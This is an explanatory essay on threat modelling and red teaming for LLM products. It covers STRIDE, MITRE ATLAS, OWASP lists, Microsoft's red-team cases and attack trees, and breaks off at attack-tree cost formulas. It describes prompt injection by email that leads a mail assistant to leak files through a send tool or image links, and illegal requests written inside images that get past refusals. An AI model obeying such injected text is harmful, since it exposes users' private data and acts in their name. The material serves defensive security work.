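# Security fundamentals for AI red teaming: threat models, attack trees and chained flaws

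## What is being tested when an AI product is red-teamed?

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI product as an adversary would, with the owner's permission, so that the owner can fix the flaws found. Most products now being tested are built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). They also contain a lot of ordinary software that fetches documents, tracks who is logged in, sends messages and displays the answer. Security specialists have attacked and defended such software for half a century, using methods that include written threat models and diagrams of an attacker's options. How much those methods help with an AI product depends on what the tester takes the product to be. Testers who see it as a model that produces text will look for bad output, while those who see it as a computer system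 containing a model will look for bad output mainly as a step towards another target.

### From war games to language models

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the name "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that they say the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union. Majumdar and his co-authors date the move into computing to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems. But authorised attempts to break into computers began earlier. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, mentions penetration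 exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems. In all of them, users could write programs that reached information they had no right to access.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the official American definition of a *red team* as a group of people authorised and organised to emulate an adversary's attack on an enterprise's security. Breaking in is only a means of showing what damage a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. The target is the whole organisation, including its people and procedures.

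In AI the term took on a narrower sense. Majumdar and colleagues quote a definition from the field in which red teaming an LLM means interacting with it to uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour. They describe an event at the hacker conference DEF CON, held less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as the largest AI red teaming exercise up to then. Both the narrower and the broader sense are now in use. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, some practitioners at outsourcing firms saw themselves as stand-ins for hackers, looking for security flaws in networks and systems. Other participants emphasised finding harmful content before the public does. Two companies that report red-teaming a product may therefore have done quite different work.

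### Testing a model and testing a product

To test a model, a tester sends it text or an image and checks whether the response contains something the developer has forbidden, such as hate speech or help with a crime. Much of this testing is now automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which an attack model writes probing inputs towards a goal set by the human tester, the target responds, and a judge model evaluates the response. This works well when the harm is in the response. But if the target sends a harmful message to a stranger and its response looks innocent, a judge model given only the response will miss the harm.

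Red-teaming an AI product tests what an attacker can make the whole system do. The fullest public account of this work comes from Microsoft, which set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The products include models on their own and "systems", the paper's term for applications that connect a model to other software. The figures are Microsoft's own, and they count the testing done, not how much the team found.

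Two of their cases show the difference. In one, the team tested a model that takes both images and text. It usually refused requests for illegal content typed as text, but often complied when similar requests appeared as writing in an image. The team attributed this flaw in the model to insufficient safety training. In the other, the team examined a service that used generative AI to process video, and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling component. A specially made video file could cause the service to send requests to internal resources that the uploader was not authorized to reach. The owners updated the component and cut it off from the network. The flaw was in the video software rather than the model, so a tester who examined only model outputs would have missed it.

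Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue from cases of this kind that AI red teaming belongs inside ordinary security red teaming. They write that attackers exploit the weakest link, whether or not it is an AI component, that secure parts can combine into an insecure system, and that the right controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. They charted the papers that an earlier review had collected, 99 on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the conventional papers recorded an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers recorded a scanning stage or an attack on the surrounding software. The two literatures barely overlap, but publications are an imperfect guide to practice, since Microsoft's team plainly does both kinds of testing.

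Classical computer security is most useful for testing an AI product when an attacker wants something the product can reach, and a typical AI product can reach a good deal. It has little to offer for some other tests. Microsoft's team, for example, also studied how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, where there is no attacker and nothing to break into, and worked with psychologists and doctors on how to judge the answers. This example gives some support to the view that Sinha and colleagues set out to answer, which is that AI systems differ in kind from software and that treating AI testing as computer security would impose the wrong structure while the field is still changing fast.

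### The parts of an LLM product, and an example

Imagine a workplace assistant that reads one user's mail and files, answers questions in formatted text, and can send mail. It works with the user's permissions, and its basic version sends mail without asking the user to confirm.

Data passes through such a product in a fairly fixed order, starting with the *sources*: the developer's written instructions, the user's request, the mailbox and the file store. Strangers can put text in the mailbox if they know its address. Text from the sources then goes into the *context*, which is all the text given to the model for one call. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, assembles the context, runs the tools and applies permissions.

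The *model* then reads the context and continues it, but it can only produce text. If the user has asked when a supplier expects to deliver, the model may produce a request to search the mailbox for the supplier's name. The harness recognises this as a call to a *tool*, a function outside the model that the harness can run for it. The harness runs the search, adds the messages it finds to the context and calls the model again. This can repeat several times. Eventually the model writes an answer, and the *display* turns it into headings, links and pictures on the user's screen.

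The display can leak data without using the mail tool. To show a picture from the web, the program has to send a request to the server that hosts it, and that request can carry data to whoever runs the server.

| Part of the assistant | What it may read | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox and file store | Nothing | Hold the user's messages and files, including text from outsiders and colleagues |
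| Harness | The developer's instructions, the user's request, everything the tools return | Build the context, run tools, apply permissions |
| Model | The context only | Produce text, either an answer or a request for a tool |
| Search and read tools | Any message or file the user can open | Return the contents to the harness |
| Send tool | The draft and the addresses | Send mail to anyone, in the user's name |
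| Display | The model's answer | Show formatted text and links, load pictures from the web |

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a similar product to explain their scheme for describing attacks. A scammer emails the user a message with hidden instructions, the assistant summarises the message, and the summary contains a malicious link. This is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source makes an LLM act on instructions that its operator or user did not give. How much harm follows depends on where the link leads and what the user does with it, neither of which the model determines.

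### Assets, vulnerabilities, exploits, privileges and boundaries

NIST defines an *asset* as anything that has value to a person or organisation. Assets can be intangible, such as data, a capability or a reputation. The assistant's obvious assets are the mail and the files. The ability to send mail as the user is also an asset, because someone who gains it can deceive the user's colleagues without reading any documents.

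NIST's entry for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions from different government publications. One covers only mistakes in computer software. Under that definition, an assistant whose code runs exactly as its developers intended has no vulnerability, even if it will mail any file to any address. Most of the others define a vulnerability more broadly, as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. AI products need the broader definition because many of their weaknesses come from the way working parts are combined.

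Brooklyn College's *Information Security* page describes an *exploit* as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system, and gives software as an example. Against the assistant, the tool could be a paragraph of plain English in an email, which is easy to write and hard to recognise as an exploit.

Under NIST's main definition, a *privilege* is a right that gives its holder access to something otherwise restricted. Programs hold privileges, as people do. Strictly speaking, the assistant's model holds none, since it can only produce text. But if the harness carries out every tool request the model produces, anyone who can steer the model's text can use the harness's privileges.

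A *trust boundary* is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. Examples include the edge of a private network and the wall between two programs on the same computer. According to teaching material from Tufts University, requests that cross a trust boundary often need a check on who is asking and whether they are allowed to, and data that crosses may need to be validated or blocked. Shostack + Friends' threat-modelling blog post *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* finds no mention of the term in the 2002 edition of a standard Microsoft handbook, but a proper definition in the 2003 edition.

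A later post on the same blog, Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, drops the word "trust" because learners kept getting stuck on it. It also points out that people use "boundary" loosely for a place, for the policy that is supposed to hold there, and for the mechanism that enforces the policy. These distinctions are useful with an LLM. A designer can easily draw a boundary between a stranger's email and the user's request, and write down the policy that only the user gives orders. Inside the context, however, both are text in a single sequence, separated only by the model's trained tendency to treat them differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise defenders to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output. Under that assumption, the boundary inside the context has no dependable enforcement mechanism, so the policy has to be enforced later, in the harness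 before it runs a tool or in the display before it loads a picture.

### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which includes the *Basic Principles*, offered eight design principles for deciding such things. It presented them as lessons of experience because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. A secure system has to meet a negative requirement, that no unauthorised use ever happens, and proving this would require anticipating every threat. The situation has not changed enough to make the principles outdated, and two of them apply directly to the assistant.

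*Least privilege* requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent gets the authority to make and cancel bookings because his job requires it, but the airline may withhold the list of everyone on a flight because he doesn't need it. The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. Investigators also have fewer programs to examine when somebody has misused a privilege. The assistant does badly by this standard, because a user who asks for a summary of one message starts a program that can read every other message and write to anyone.

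*Complete mediation* is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Suppose that at noon an employee loses her permission to open the payroll folder. A system that checked her permission at nine and remembered the answer will still open the folder at one, while a system with complete mediation will check again and refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of remembered answers for this reason.

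They also concluded that a system that must check every request needs a foolproof way to identify where each one came from. This is harder now than it was then. When an assistant's harness receives a request to send mail, it can verify that the model produced the request and that the user is logged in. But it can't determine whether the user's question or a sentence in a stranger's email led the model to produce it, and a check of the user's permissions will pass in either case.

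### From chat to agents

How much this matters depends on what products can do, which has changed quickly. Bullwinkel and colleagues date the change to February 2023, when Microsoft released Bing Chat and applications began to connect LLMs to databases, tools and outside sources. Some of those applications then became *agents*, in which an LLM works in a loop, choosing tools and acting on their results. The workplace assistant is a modest example. Without its tools, it could answer only from what the user types, as older chatbots did, and an attacker would have far less to gain.

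By 2026 the shift was well advanced. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) describes agents that plan over many steps, run code, change files and keep a memory between tasks, and reports their use in coding, customer support and automated office work. It reviews papers rather than products, so it does not estimate what share of products have made the shift.

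Hossain and colleagues sorted 85 security papers from 2023 to 2025 by their primary type of vulnerability. They found that 66% dealt mainly with what goes into an agent, such as prompt injection. Only four papers (4.7%) dealt mainly with what an agent does, such as misuse of its tools or escape from the closed environment meant to contain it. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a study that followed a malicious email all the way to an unwanted tool call could easily be counted among the papers on input.

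## How is a threat model of an AI product drawn up?

A threat model is a written account of what a system is, what could go wrong with it, who could cause that and what its owners will do about it. Teams commonly write one by answering four questions in order: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good job? *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) calls these the Four Question Framework and argues that they also work for AI agents. Developers can ask the questions early in the design process, when the product is still easy to change. Red teams can ask them about a finished product to decide what to attack first.

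### What are we working on?

Most teams draw a *data-flow diagram*, which shows where data comes from, where it goes and what handles it on the way. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) describes the diagram's four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the product, processes are running programs, data stores hold data, and data flows are the arrows between them. The analyst then draws trust boundaries across the arrows.

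For the workplace assistant, the external entities are the user, anyone who can email the user, and the web servers that supply pictures. The data stores are the mailbox, the file store and the developer's written instructions. The processes are the harness, the model, the search and read tools, the send tool and the display, which runs in the user's browser. The arrows run from the user and the data stores to the harness, from the harness to the model and back, and then from the harness to a tool or the display. Two arrows leave the product, one from the send tool to any email address and one from the display to the web servers.

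Three of these flows cross trust boundaries that matter for almost every attack on the assistant. In the first, the harness copies outside mail into the context, where the model reads a stranger's text alongside the user's request. In the second, model output reaches the tool runner, the part of the harness that carries out tool requests. Text that a stranger may have influenced then becomes an action with the user's permissions. In the third, model output reaches the browser, which will fetch any image the output links to.

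A diagram with one box labelled "AI assistant" would leave out the trust boundaries at the tool runner and the browser, because both lie between parts of the product. Missing boundaries are easy to overlook. Shostack describes a student who thought an LLM-drawn diagram was "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries and the class had discussed why they matter.

The analyst also writes down assumptions, because they determine which threats apply. For example, a team that assumes the company's mail server rejects every forged sender address can drop some threats from the list, but will have to put them back if the assumption turns out to be false.

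### What can go wrong?

STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat named for their initials, is the best-known aid to answering this question. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) recommended it to all of Microsoft's product teams. The memo appeared in an internal journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, did not become public for more than a decade. It defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on system resources, such as files or data in transit.

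Threats in each category violate one property that a secure system should have. The properties in the table come from an encyclopedia article, *STRIDE model*, and the examples apply the categories to the assistant.

| Category | Property it violates | A threat to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | Authenticity | An outsider forges a message from the user's manager, and the assistant reports it as the manager's |
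| Tampering: changing data without permission | Integrity | Hidden text in a supplier's message makes the assistant misstate a price in its summary |
| Repudiation: denying an action that nobody can then prove | Non-repudiability | A damaging message goes out in the user's name, and the log cannot show whether the user or a stranger's email prompted it |
| Information disclosure: showing data to people who should not see it | Confidentiality | An answer contains a picture whose web address carries text from a private file |
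| Denial of service: making the system unusable | Availability | An outsider sends enormous messages that use up the assistant's daily allowance of model calls |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers beyond those granted | Authorization | Someone who may only write to the user gets the assistant to write to the user's colleagues |

Analysts can apply the list to each element of the diagram in turn, or to each interaction, such as a tool returning a message to the harness. In the per-element version, the categories that apply depend on the kind of element. Spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows; and all six categories apply to processes.

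Checking each element of a system diagram against threat categories can take a lot of work. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, a 2025 case study by Nagaraja and Bahsi, models a system in which an LLM answers questions from patients and doctors. The diagram has five external entities, 33 data flows, seven processes, four data stores and eight trust boundaries. The per-element rules used in the study, which assign four categories to a data store, yield 167 pairs of element and category to examine for specific threats. The published analysis works through one element of each kind.

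Nagaraja and Bahsi drew the LLM as a process, partly because treating it as a data store would have left out spoofing and elevation of privilege. If they had called a model hosted by another company, they would have drawn it as an external entity and looked mainly at spoofing and repudiation. That would be risky for the assistant, because they class prompt injection as tampering, which would not be on the model's checklist. The analyst could still find prompt injection by examining the flow of mail into the context, if the diagram shows that flow.

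Prompt injection doesn't belong to a single STRIDE category. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) puts it under elevation of privilege, but it could also count as spoofing if a stranger's text imitates the developer's instructions. The choice of category hardly matters for finding threats, as long as somebody writes the threat down, but it does matter when people count threats by category or compare two teams' lists.

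Harm to a user who attacks nothing fits the six categories much worse. Suppose the assistant invents a delivery date and the user turns a customer away because of it. Nobody has impersonated anyone, read a private file or exceeded a permission. Kohnfelder and Garg's phrase "malicious or otherwise" allows for accidents, but their definition requires an effect on system resources, and here every file is intact. An analyst could stretch "integrity" to cover the invented date after the fact, but going through the categories beforehand would probably not have brought it to mind.

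Bias is another risk that STRIDE would not lead a team to test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a text-to-image generator by asking for people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without naming a gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The actor in this test was an average user.

Kohnfelder and Garg knew their categories were incomplete and added a list of threats that software alone could not deal with. One of these was *privilege misuse*, in which someone with administrator rights edits a document from an untrusted source or browses an untrusted website. The assistant does much the same whenever it reads mail from a stranger with all of the user's permissions. The answer in 1999 was a policy against doing such things from a privileged account. An assistant that has to read incoming mail can follow that policy only if its designers give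 it fewer permissions.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz adapt the STRIDE categories to AI. Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, and tampering becomes poisoning, which means planting bad examples in training data or altering the model. Repudiation becomes the loss of an output's provenance, the record of where it came from. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data by querying the model repeatedly. Denial of service becomes exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing the model's safety training.

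These versions bring in threats that the original examples do not suggest, but a team that used only the rewritten list would miss others. For example, asking about model inversion would not help a team find the assistant's leak of a private file through an image URL, because the file was never in the training data. It is safer to add the AI versions to the original six than to replace the originals.

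### Starting from the harm

STRIDE starts from the parts of a system, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft's AI red team start from the attack. They describe every attack by the system under test, the actor whom the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and a technique is a method of completing that stage. The team also records the procedure, meaning the exact steps needed to reproduce the attack.

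For a leak from the assistant, the actor could be an outsider who knows the user's email address, the technique would be prompt injection by email, and the impact would be that the outsider receives a confidential file. The scheme allows several weaknesses per attack, and this attack exploits at least two. The model does not reliably separate instructions from data, and the harness sends mail without asking the user. Recording both is useful because different people can fix them.

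Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to choose it first and work backwards through the paths an adversary could take to it. They find this more likely to produce useful results than starting from attack strategies. To identify possible impacts, they ask what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, won't obey instructions hidden in it, so testing for that wastes time. The same model poses much more risk when summarising patient records than when helping with creative writing.

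The tester works backwards from the leaked file and finds that its contents could leave the assistant through either the send tool or a request for a picture. Both routes require the file's contents to be in the context and the model to produce output that triggers the tool or the request. The attacker's text must also reach the context before the model produces that output. These conditions, written down, are the start of an attack tree, a diagram that shows which steps towards an attacker's goal are alternatives and which must occur together.

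This approach can miss threats because the team must first choose which impacts to consider, and Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that real-world harm is often hard to anticipate. If a team doesn't think of the assistant running out of its allowance of model calls, it won't work backwards to find how that could happen. An analyst using STRIDE can find this threat because the method requires them to consider availability, even if nobody was worried about it. The two methods take different amounts of time, so a team with a few days might start from three or four serious impacts, then use STRIDE to look for threats it missed.

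Both methods allow for people with no hostile intent, but the Microsoft scheme requires testers to name the actor, who can be an ordinary user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately. But they take most of their vocabulary from attacks. For example, their record of tests on a chatbot names a "distressed user" as the actor but lists "defense evasion", a term for getting past safeguards, as one of the tactics.

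### Catalogues of known attacks

Where possible, Bullwinkel and colleagues take the names of tactics and techniques from two catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK covers attacks on conventional systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends ATLAS as a shared vocabulary that can support threat modelling. ATLAS also contains defensive measures and case studies.

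ATLAS has grown quickly and changes often, so a threat model based on it should include the version number. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0, from September 2025. That version also introduced grades for the evidence behind each technique, with "feasible" for one that has worked in a research or academic setting. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in version 5.1.0, from November 2025, and reports further additions in version 5.4.0, from February 2026. In May 2026, Cunningham (2026) of MITRE announced more techniques, defensive measures and case studies, and a filter for the evidence grades.

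OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes shorter lists, including the top ten risks for LLM applications and the top ten for agentic applications. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) cites prompt injection (LLM01) from the first and the hijacking of an agent's goal (ASI01) from the second. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, writing in May 2026, cite the 2025 release of the LLM list.

The edition of the OWASP list also matters, because OWASP has reused its numbers. LLM02 was insecure output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it) in the list that Nagaraja and Bahsi consulted in October 2024, but it is the disclosure of sensitive information in the list that Shostack cites in July 2026. A report that labels a finding "LLM02" without giving the year could mean either.

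A catalogue can help a team find attacks it would not have thought of, and common names make reports easier to compare. It can also help with analysis, as when MITRE (2026) mapped the behaviour of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to techniques in its ATLAS catalogue and drew the flow of the attack to find chokepoints, the techniques attackers rely on.

But the catalogues have different gaps. Nagaraja and Bahsi compared the 2024 OWASP and ATLAS lists and found three OWASP entries with no direct equivalent in ATLAS: insecure output handling, excessive agency (giving an LLM too much power to act) and overreliance. The assistant faces insecure output handling at the browser and excessive agency at the tool runner. A team working only from ATLAS at that time would have had no ready-made entry for the threats at these two of the assistant's three main boundaries.

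Even a complete catalogue of threats does not describe the assistant itself. The OWASP list includes excessive agency, but someone on the team still has to notice that this send tool accepts any address. *MCPThreatHive*, which concerns the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, adds that neither OWASP list covers how several tools combine. A search tool and a send tool may each be acceptable alone, but having both creates the threat to the assistant.

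### Shostack's shorter list for the LLM

Shostack thinks most existing aids are either too general or too laborious for a team that simply calls an LLM from its product. His alternative, PHANTOM-B, lists eight threats: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He uses "hallucination" to mean output that conflicts with facts, mathematics or common sense, and "anthropomorphization" to mean crediting an LLM with human motives. A team goes through the list for each LLM in its diagram and asks how each threat could show up there.

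He argues for a narrow list because tools built for one purpose can be very good at it, and he compares PHANTOM-B to the fixed-focal-length lenses that professional photographers buy instead of zooms. STRIDE still applies to the whole system, including the parts outside the LLM. He also warns that a specific threat may be hard to file under any one entry. He wants people to use the entries as prompts for thinking, so they don't have to settle where prompt injection belongs.

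For the assistant, the list does well where STRIDE did badly. Hallucination covers the invented delivery date, and over-reliance covers the user who acted on it without checking. Shostack's accompanying questions, about what the LLM controls and where information can be disclosed, should lead a team to the send tool and perhaps to the picture request. For problems in the surrounding software, however, the list offers little beyond "missing security engineering", which Shostack calls a catch-all. A team that used only PHANTOM-B would have just that entry to cover the outdated video component in Microsoft's tests.

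The list also leaves out the concerns of people who train models, and it contains no defences. Shostack compares it with other tools and rates it low in effort to learn and use, and ATLAS high. He is judging his own method, and he offers no experiment to support the ratings. He advises anyone unsure to try the list, which takes little effort because it has only eight entries.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE and the OWASP list for LLMs cannot be used to trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tool use. It instead uses MAESTRO, a Cloud Security Alliance framework that divides an agentic system into seven layers. Shostack, by contrast, holds that ordinary data-flow diagrams can include LLMs and tool servers without being extended.

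A threat model diagram can show an agent's memory as a data store, and STRIDE will then prompt the analyst to consider whether someone could tamper with it. The procedure of examining one element at a time is more open to objection, because an analyst can correctly record that a stranger may alter the memory and stop there, without asking which tool the agent will use a week later because of what it remembers.

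### What will we do about it?

For each threat, the team now decides whether to remove, reduce or accept it. STRIDE offers a first hint, because each violated property suggests a kind of defence. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012), a consultant's account, pairs information disclosure with access control and encryption. The hint may be too general. For example, encrypting the connection would not stop the assistant's picture leak, because the browser would still send the private text to the attacker's server, only over an encrypted connection. A rule that stops the display from loading pictures from unknown servers would address the leak.

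Threat lists tend to contain more threats than a team has the budget to address. *strideSEA* (2025) warns of a "threat explosion", in which threat-modelling tools generate many threats that don't apply to the system. It recommends analysing threats further before building countermeasures, because STRIDE alone doesn't measure how easily an attacker could carry out a threat or how much damage it would do.

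A common way to rank threats is to multiply likelihood by impact. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz score both from 1 to 5. An attack that needs little expertise and has automated tools gets a likelihood of 5. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low. They gave an email that injected instructions into their test chatbot a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, for a critical score of 20. They acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgment.

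A score also depends on the situation. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates an attack that wastes a model's computing budget as more severe when the attacker needs no privileges. An attacker also needs no privileges to email the assistant. If only colleagues could write to the mailbox, the same injection should get a lower likelihood score.

One threat may need defences in several places. Nagaraja and Bahsi found prompt injection both in the flow from the user to the web application and in the LLM. They suggest filtering the input to the application and tuning the LLM to reject improper prompts. Security staff would normally do the filtering and data scientists the tuning, and the two groups often work separately. The threat model can at least show each group what the other is supposed to cover.

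A team can reasonably accept a threat if it writes down why. Kohnfelder and Garg thought it reasonable in many cases not to address denial of service, but they still wanted the team to identify each case and give its reasons. A company might accept that a flood of long messages could stop the assistant's summaries for an afternoon, but it would be harder to defend letting the assistant send mail to any address without confirmation.

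### Did we do a good job?

A team can check whether the threat model is correct and complete, and whether the defences work. The most careful measurements of correctness and completeness come from university courses. Scandariato and colleagues had teams of master's students, 57 students in all, apply STRIDE to an online newspaper-publishing system. The researchers marked the teams' threats against Microsoft's published threat trees, checklists of possible threats for each kind of element. They call the study descriptive because it had no comparison group.

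In the first two years of the study, the average team spent about 25 hours on the task. It found 21 valid threats, reported five invalid ones and missed 39. On average, 19% of the threats a team reported were invalid, and the team missed 64% of those that applied. In the third year, when the system had login and permission checks, the figures were slightly worse, at 24% and 69%. Teams that spent longer did not tend to find more valid threats. The students thought the method was fairly easy, and the researchers had the impression that most didn't realise how much they had missed.

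The exercise still helped the students. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams had assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they specified strong passwords, secure transmission and sessions that time out. There were only four teams, and none repeated the task without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the system a second time.

The share of reported threats that are wrong varies a good deal between studies. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, randomly assigned 45 students to the per-element or per-interaction version of STRIDE and had them analyse a home-monitoring system, nearly all in pairs. On average, 60% of the threats a per-element team reported were wrong, compared with 57% for a per-interaction team. In the 2018 experiment they were replicating, the figures were 38% and 42%.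 Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision between the two versions.

The higher figures partly reflect strict marking. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if it had no written description or was in the wrong category, and one team had 63 errors. They did not measure missed threats. False alarms ranged from about a fifth to three fifths of reported threats among students with little experience of the method.

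Professionals probably do better than students, but there is little data on how much better. According to Scandariato and colleagues, Microsoft has never published figures on STRIDE's effectiveness. The Microsoft consultant wrote in 2012 that every customer engagement over roughly nine months had revealed insecure design issues. This is compatible with the student results, since a team can find a serious flaw every time and still miss most of the flaws present.

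The experiments also provide little direct evidence about LLM products. Neither the newspaper system nor the home monitor contained an LLM, and Scandariato and colleagues could count a threat as missed only if Microsoft's trees included it. In their healthcare study, Nagaraja and Bahsi showed that an analyst can complete the method on an LLM system, but they did not count missed threats or carry out any attacks. They also set overreliance aside and assumed the LLM's outputs were trustworthy, so their analysis excludes cases where a patient believes a wrong answer.

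*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compares three threat-modelling methods on one system that uses generative AI. Measured against the OWASP list, the methods best covered threats to the model and its input, such as prompt injection and poisoning. Hossain and colleagues found a similar emphasis on input in the research literature. This is a reason to recheck the assistant's tool runner and browser before calling its threat model finished.

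LLMs can also draft threat models. *ASTRIDE* (2025) describes a platform for agentic applications that uses models able to read diagrams. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tested a different tool, STRIDE-GPT, on a protocol that lets agents make payments. Five runs produced, fully or in part, 32 of the 48 threats in a catalogue the researchers had built with MAESTRO. An LLM judged which threats matched. The score measures agreement between the two lists, so it does not account for threats missing from both. Such a draft is a useful start, but somebody who knows the product still has to look for threats it missed.

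Attack tests can check whether the defences work. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran one on a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and took customer emails into its context. They wrote 50 adversarial prompts in five groups of ten and ran each three times, for 150 attempts. Two reviewers counted an attempt as successful if the model strayed from its task, revealed its developer's instructions or produced prohibited content. The researchers then stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and put markers around email text to identify it as data. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

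The test shows that the chatbot was vulnerable and that these two changes together stopped most of a particular set of attacks on it. This is valuable to the chatbot's owner but provides very little evidence for STRIDE-AI as a method, because no other team analysed the same chatbot with plain STRIDE or with no method at all, and OWASP's list already ranked prompt injection first. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't describe attackers who rewrote their prompts to get past the new defences, and they name the reliance on a single system as a primary limitation. The percentages also look rounded, since each group had 30 attempts and 85% of 30 is not a whole number.

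After the fix they lowered the likelihood score from 4 to 2, which brought the risk down to medium. The new score may be too low for an attack by email, which takes little effort to repeat. If each message had an independent 15% chance of success, ten messages would have about an 80% chance of at least one success, the same as a single message before the fix. Real attempts are not independent, and some prompts may fail every time, so the true figure could be lower. It could also be higher if the attacker learned from each failure.

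It is also unclear what the successful attacks did. In one published example, the model announced that it had given the attacker administrator rights and printed what looked like a list of users and passwords. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say the model executed the commands, but their description of the set-up mentions no user database and no tool that could change an account. The reviewers classified the responses, so the model may have made it all up. A data-flow diagram of the chatbot would show whether the model could execute commands, because it would include an arrow from the model's output to any tool runner.

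## How does an attack tree work, and what can be calculated from it?

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it underneath, showing which steps are alternatives and which must be combined. An analyst who can assign a number to each of the smallest steps can calculate a number for the goal, such as the cost of the cheapest attack or the chance that an attack succeeds. The arithmetic is easy, but the results are badly wrong when steps that look separate share a cause, as they often do in LLM products.

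### From fault trees to attack trees

Since 1961, engineers have drawn *fault trees* to find the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the security version to 1991, when Weiss introduced *threat logic trees*. The goal in Weiss's example was to gain administrator privileges on a Unix computer. One way was to obtain the administrator's password, and one way to do that was to guess it. Weiss divided guessing into two smaller steps, obtaining the password file and finding a guessable password. Weiss also described the basic calculation, in which the analyst gives values to the smallest steps and works upwards.

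The name "attack tree" first appeared in 1998, in a paper by Salter and colleagues, although people often credit it to Schneier alone. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a tree for opening a safe. The goal, opening the safe, is the *root*. Under it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. The root is an *OR node* because it holds if at least one of the nodes directly below it holds. Further down, eavesdropping is an *AND node*, which holds only if all the nodes directly below it hold. The eavesdropper has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination. A *leaf* is a step that the analyst does not break down further.

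In *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues define a successful attack as a part of the tree that includes the root, everything directly below each AND node it reaches, and at least one branch below each OR node it reaches. The simplest way to look for such attacks is to mark each leaf possible or impossible and work upwards. Schneier did this with his tree for opening a safe and was left with two attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

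Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, recommends using only OR nodes in a new tree and shows that outlines mixing AND and OR nodes are easy to misread. This is sound advice for collecting threats, but a tree with only OR nodes cannot show that a leak from the workplace assistant needs several conditions at once, and that a defender can stop the leak by blocking any one of them.

### Calculating a cost

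If the leaves carry costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, because the attacker needs only one. An AND node costs the sum of its branches, because the attacker has to pay for all of them:

- OR node: cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)
- AND node: cost = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

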